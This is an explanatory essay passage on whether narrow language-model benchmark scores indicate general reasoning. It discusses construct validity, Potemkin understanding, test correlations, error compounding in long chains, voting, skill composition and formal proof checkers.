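Psychologists test the first claim with a nomological network, the set of relations that a theory predicts between one measure and others. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) applies the idea to language models. Its example is a three-level theory of human abilities. Narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence or solving a syllogism, are at the bottom. Broad capabilities such as reasoning are in the middle, and a general factor that links them is at the top. Since reasoning is a weighted combination of many tasks, no single task can measure it.

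Researchers can then check the network's predictions. Two independently built tests of sequence continuation should rank models similarly. Reasoning scores should rise with working memory scores and have little to do with emotional intelligence scores. If a prediction fails, the tests or the theory could be at fault. Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first, because AI researchers have only begun to validate theirs. He accepts that a theory of human abilities may not fit language models, but he would still start from it, because people who hear that a model is good at reasoning will assume it has the abilities that go with reasoning in humans.

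Few test-makers check such predictions. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers, published up to 2024, that introduced tests of language models. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and an argument that the tasks were realistic was enough to count. About a third (35.2%) compared their test with other tests of the same ability, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Of the papers that defined what they were measuring, nearly half used a contested definition. These percentages are approximate because pairs of reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately well.

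Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators and therefore uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's score on it would not predict how the model handles the same problems with larger numbers.

### Defining a concept and using it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why a short exam that works for people can fail for models. People misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get both the definition and the poems wrong, so a correct definition is good evidence that a person can recognise a haiku. A language model may give a correct definition because it has read many, whether or not it can use the concept.

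Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2% of their definitions were correct. The table shows how the models then did with the concepts they had defined correctly.

| Task | "Potemkin rate" | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Write an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example so that it fits or no longer fits | 0.40 | 40% |

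The first rate is double the share of wrong answers, because Mancoridis and colleagues scaled it so that guessing would score 1. A forum post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that this inflates the figures. Correcting for guessing is reasonable, and Cohen's kappa does it too, but a reader could easily take 0.55 to mean that the models got more than half the answers wrong.

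The post's other, more serious objection is that people can also define concepts they can't apply. Mancoridis and colleagues respond to this concern with examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make. In one, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that did not follow it, and then recognised that they did not rhyme. Such examples are persuasive, but human scores on the same tasks would be better evidence of how much larger the gap between defining and applying a concept is in models.

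They also had models write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them in a separate query whether it fitted the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, and o3-mini, a reasoning model, less than 2%. DeepSeek-R1 was almost as consistent as o3-mini but still misjudged about 24% of the examples in the main experiment. It may have had a stable but mistaken idea of some concepts, or disagreed with the people who labelled the examples. Behavioural scientists labelled Reddit posts as examples of psychological biases, for instance, and reasonable people could differ about some of those labels. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025.

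### Explaining science and forecasting it

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, report a similar gap in a newer model. They wrote questions about 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. Given four options, GPT-5.4 chose the approach behind an advance 79.2% of the time. When asked whether an advance would happen by a given date, it was right 49.1% of the time, less than the 57% it would have scored by always answering "no".

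GPT-5.4's 49.1% score is for advances made after its training data ended. It scored only about 50% on earlier advances, which it could have read about, so a lack of foresight can't fully explain the low score. Some of the questions may be nearly impossible to answer by reasoning. One is whether a certain kind of opioid compound will strengthen morphine's painkilling effect in mice, and another is whether it will fail to. Reasoning might narrow down the mechanisms but not be enough to predict which result a laboratory will publish. If expert scientists also scored about 50%, the nature of the questions would explain the low scores better than weaknesses in the models would.

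### Correlations between tests

The best evidence that narrow scores predict broader ability comes from comparing many models. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analysed the scores of 19 models on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. A single weighted average of the five accounted for 90% of the variation. Psychologists call this a general factor, and in people it typically accounts for 40–60%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation across ten tests and 156 models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study in which the figure was 65.6%.

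A general factor can appear without any general ability. In a school with pupils of all ages, shoe size correlates with reading ability because older children have bigger feet and read better. Newer models likewise do better on almost everything. When Krakauer removed the steady improvement over time, the factor's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. That adjustment doesn't remove other common causes, such as size and cost, which can differ greatly between models released in the same month. Developers also train on overlapping text and aim for high scores on the same well-known tests.

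Krakauer also argues that specialisation is hidden beneath the general factor. With the factor removed, the remaining correlations between tests were mostly negative, averaging −0.24, which he reads as a sign that gaining one ability weakens another. But removing the factor roughly amounts to subtracting each model's average score, and this produces negative correlations because a model that is above its own average on one test must be below it on others. With five tests that count about equally, the expected correlation is −1 ÷ (5 − 1), or −0.25, even if gaining one ability never weakens another.

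Given these correlations, a model that beats another on a mathematics test will probably beat it on a science test too. But a ranking of models doesn't show how uneven one model's abilities are. The model that defines concepts best may also apply them best, yet still be much worse at applying them than at defining them. The correlations also don't show that training a model to do better on one test would improve its performance on the others. Strong correlations between all the tests make it harder to say what any one of them measures, because a high "reasoning" score may only mean that the model is good in general.

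### The arithmetic of long chains

Whether narrow steps can combine into something larger depends first on how reliable they are. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and one mistake ruins the result, then:

chance that n steps all succeed = pⁿ

| Reliability of each step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | about 69 steps |
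| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | about 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | about 6,931 steps |

These three systems would score almost the same on a test of single steps, but each can complete chains about ten times as long as the system above it can. Small gains on short tests can therefore hide large gains on long tasks, as *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out.

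"The Illusion of Diminishing Returns" tested whether a model's accuracy per turn stays constant over a long task. Each model received a list of words with a number for each, then one word per turn, and had to give the running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but its chance of having made no mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken about 69 turns.

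The steps were not independent. When Sinha and colleagues put wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, models made more mistakes on later ones, and larger models were just as vulnerable. Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before each answer did not have this problem. In a separate test, the researchers gave the models all the words at once and looked for the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, reached 2,176 words. If errors were independent, that would mean about one mistake in 10,000 steps.

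### How checking changes the odds

Suppose each step is 99% reliable, and the system retries a step whenever a check catches a mistake, which it does nine times in ten. If the check never rejects a correct step and each new attempt is independent, the reliability of each step rises to about 99.9%. The chance of completing 100 steps correctly then rises from 37% to 90%.

Voting can do even better. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, asked a model for the same step repeatedly until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. With a single wrong alternative, the chance of choosing correctly is:

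pᵏ ÷ (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

Requiring an answer to lead by k votes raises the odds that it is right to the power k. If each vote is right 99% of the time, the odds are 99 to 1, and requiring a lead of two votes makes them 9,801 to 1. The chance of completing 100 steps without an error is then about 99%.

Meyerson and colleagues used this method on the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, received only the current position, the previous move and a general strategy, and chose one move at a time. The system accepted a move only once it led by three votes, and discarded answers that were badly formatted or unusually long. The system made every move correctly, while the single models in Apple's study failed at eight to ten disks.

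The researchers supplied both the strategy and the division into steps, so the experiment shows that a model can carry out a method reliably, but not whether it could find one. Voting also depends on errors not recurring on the same positions. In two separate runs on 10,000 positions, GPT-4.1 mini got no position wrong in both. If a model usually gives the same wrong answer on a position, adding votes makes that answer more likely to win.

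### Getting easy questions right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how scattered leading models' mistakes are on questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants.

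Some of that drop is to be expected, since four independent answers at 97% reliability would all be right only 89% of the time. The questions are also unusually hard for models, because the researchers built each group around a question that at least one of five models had got wrong. When models only had to succeed occasionally, the five best all scored 100%. They seem to have the necessary abilities but don't use them every time, a weakness that voting can correct. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

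### Putting known skills together

Reliable narrow skills don't add up to general reasoning if a model can't combine them. The model can't learn every combination separately, because the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of steps, as *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) notes. For example, ten skills used in chains of five give 100,000 possible sequences.

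Several experiments have trained models on separate skills and tested them on problems that combine those skills. *OMEGA* (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach pairs of mathematical skills separately. Models often got more than 69% on each skill but mostly failed on problems that needed both. Errors on the individual skills could explain some of this, because two independent skills at 69% would both succeed only 48% of the time. Such errors can't explain the result in *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), where a model with 1.5 billion parameters performed every skill perfectly by itself. When it had to combine two skills, its median success rate was 0%, and no pair reached 10%. Adding neutral filler to the input didn't disrupt the individual skills, so an unfamiliar layout was not the cause.

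A little practice at combining skills seems to make a large difference. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models had to solve a chain of algebra problems, using each result in the next. The models could solve the individual problems, but reinforcement learning on chains of three to five helped only if they had first seen worked examples of two-problem chains. The paper acknowledges that an earlier study found the opposite, that reinforcement learning could teach a model to combine skills it already had.

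*Composition-RL* (2026) found that training on two-part problems also helped with three-part ones. A model with 4 billion parameters reached 69% accuracy, compared with 40% after the same kind of training on single problems. A model with 30 billion parameters reached 78%, compared with 58%. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), models learned to reach a target by combining three or four numbers, then solved nearly 70% of puzzles with five numbers and about 40% of those with six. These two figures count a puzzle as solved if any of 32 attempts was right, so they measure what the models could sometimes do.

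Combining methods therefore looks like a separate skill, which models can learn from short chains of methods and extend to somewhat longer ones. Most of this evidence comes from small models trained on artificial problems. Leading models have seen far more examples of people combining methods, and may need no special practice at it.

### Proof checkers

Mathematics offers the clearest case of a narrow competence that makes a much broader one possible. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that reads a proof in a formal language and tests whether each step follows, by fixed rules, from axioms, definitions and theorems already proved. Consider the claim that two odd numbers add up to an even one:

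1. Write the numbers as 2m + 1 and 2n + 1, where m and n are whole numbers.
2. Their sum is 2m + 2n + 2.
3. That equals 2 × (m + n + 1), which is even.

A proof checker would accept a formal version of this argument. It would reject an argument that the rule always holds because it held for a thousand pairs of odd numbers. The checker is almost perfectly reliable because the part that decides whether a proof is valid is a fairly small program that people can inspect.

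A checker makes even a very unreliable source of proofs useful. Suppose a model produces a correct proof once in 1,000 attempts. If it makes 5,000 attempts, there is a 99% chance that at least one is correct, and the checker will find it. Voting would fail here unless the correct proof were more common than any wrong one.

This works only if the checker is extremely reliable. If it wrongly accepted 1% of faulty proofs, those 5,000 attempts would yield about five correct proofs and 50 faulty ones, all marked as valid. A language model judging its own work would usually make mistakes much more often than that, which is why this kind of search has gone furthest in fields where results can be checked automatically.

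Kelly and colleagues mention two results from 2026 that used formal checking. One concerned the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected with prime numbers. In the other, OpenAI's system proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Nobody had to trust the system's reasoning, because the checker tested the finished argument.

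A proof checker confirms only the formal statement it receives. People still have to read that statement and its definitions to judge whether it expresses what mathematicians wanted to know. For example, a theorem that allows an outside force is different from one that doesn't. Legal arguments and forecasts have no comparable checker, so models' success with a checker in mathematics is weak evidence of how well they reason in those fields.

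### Where the general reasoning lies

The checker hardly counts as a general reasoner. It applies the same rules to a school exercise as to a famous conjecture, and it never proposes a step. The search seems a better candidate, though it need not be intelligent either. A program that tried every possible proof in order of length would eventually prove any provable statement. But if there were 50 possible moves at each step, a 20-step proof would be one of about 10³⁴ sequences. A system that finds it within days must be choosing promising moves, and much of its mathematical ability lies in those choices.

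One could credit the whole system, since neither the model nor the proof checker would produce a reliable theorem alone. That is right if the question is whether the system can prove theorems, but predicting how the model will reason where no checker exists requires testing the model alone. Researchers could measure how much each part contributes by giving the same checker to a much weaker model, or by removing the checker and having experts grade the proofs.

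This division of labour fits the view that general reasoning is nothing more than many narrow skills, well combined. An engineer who designs a bridge recognises familiar kinds of problem, applies known methods in a sensible order and checks the results. On this view, choosing the next step is another skill that a system can learn from practice, and generality depends on how many skills the system has, how reliable they are and how freely it can combine them. The gains from training on short chains support this view, as does the million-move solution to the Tower of Hanoi.

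The view that narrow competences add up to general reasoning has most difficulty with problems that require a competence the system lacks. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) trained models on basic operations with one-dimensional data, then tested them on building more complex structures that required operations they had not practised. The basic training did not transfer strongly to these tasks.

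François Chollet, the computer scientist who created ARC, defined intelligence in 2019 as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it needed. Suppose two systems both score 90% on a new kind of puzzle, one after five examples and the other after 50,000. If both started with the same knowledge, the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition, despite the equal scores. As Krakauer summarises the argument, enough training data can produce skill without any general capacity to reason. A large collection of narrow competences would then show mainly how much its developers had spent on training.

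This definition is hard to apply because it requires measuring what a system already knew. A language model may learn a puzzle from five examples because its training included thousands of similar ones, and outsiders can rarely check whether it did. People also bring years of experience to any new puzzle. And a system that already had every skill its users needed would be useful even if it learned nothing new.

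The two views differ less when applied to a growing library of proofs. Once a checker has accepted a theorem, later proofs can use it as a single step, however long its own proof was. This turns a combination of old skills into a new one and makes later chains shorter and less likely to fail. A language model does not automatically gain new skills like this, because its parameters normally stay fixed while it works. If it finds a useful method in one conversation, it has to find it again in the next unless someone saves the method or trains the model on it.
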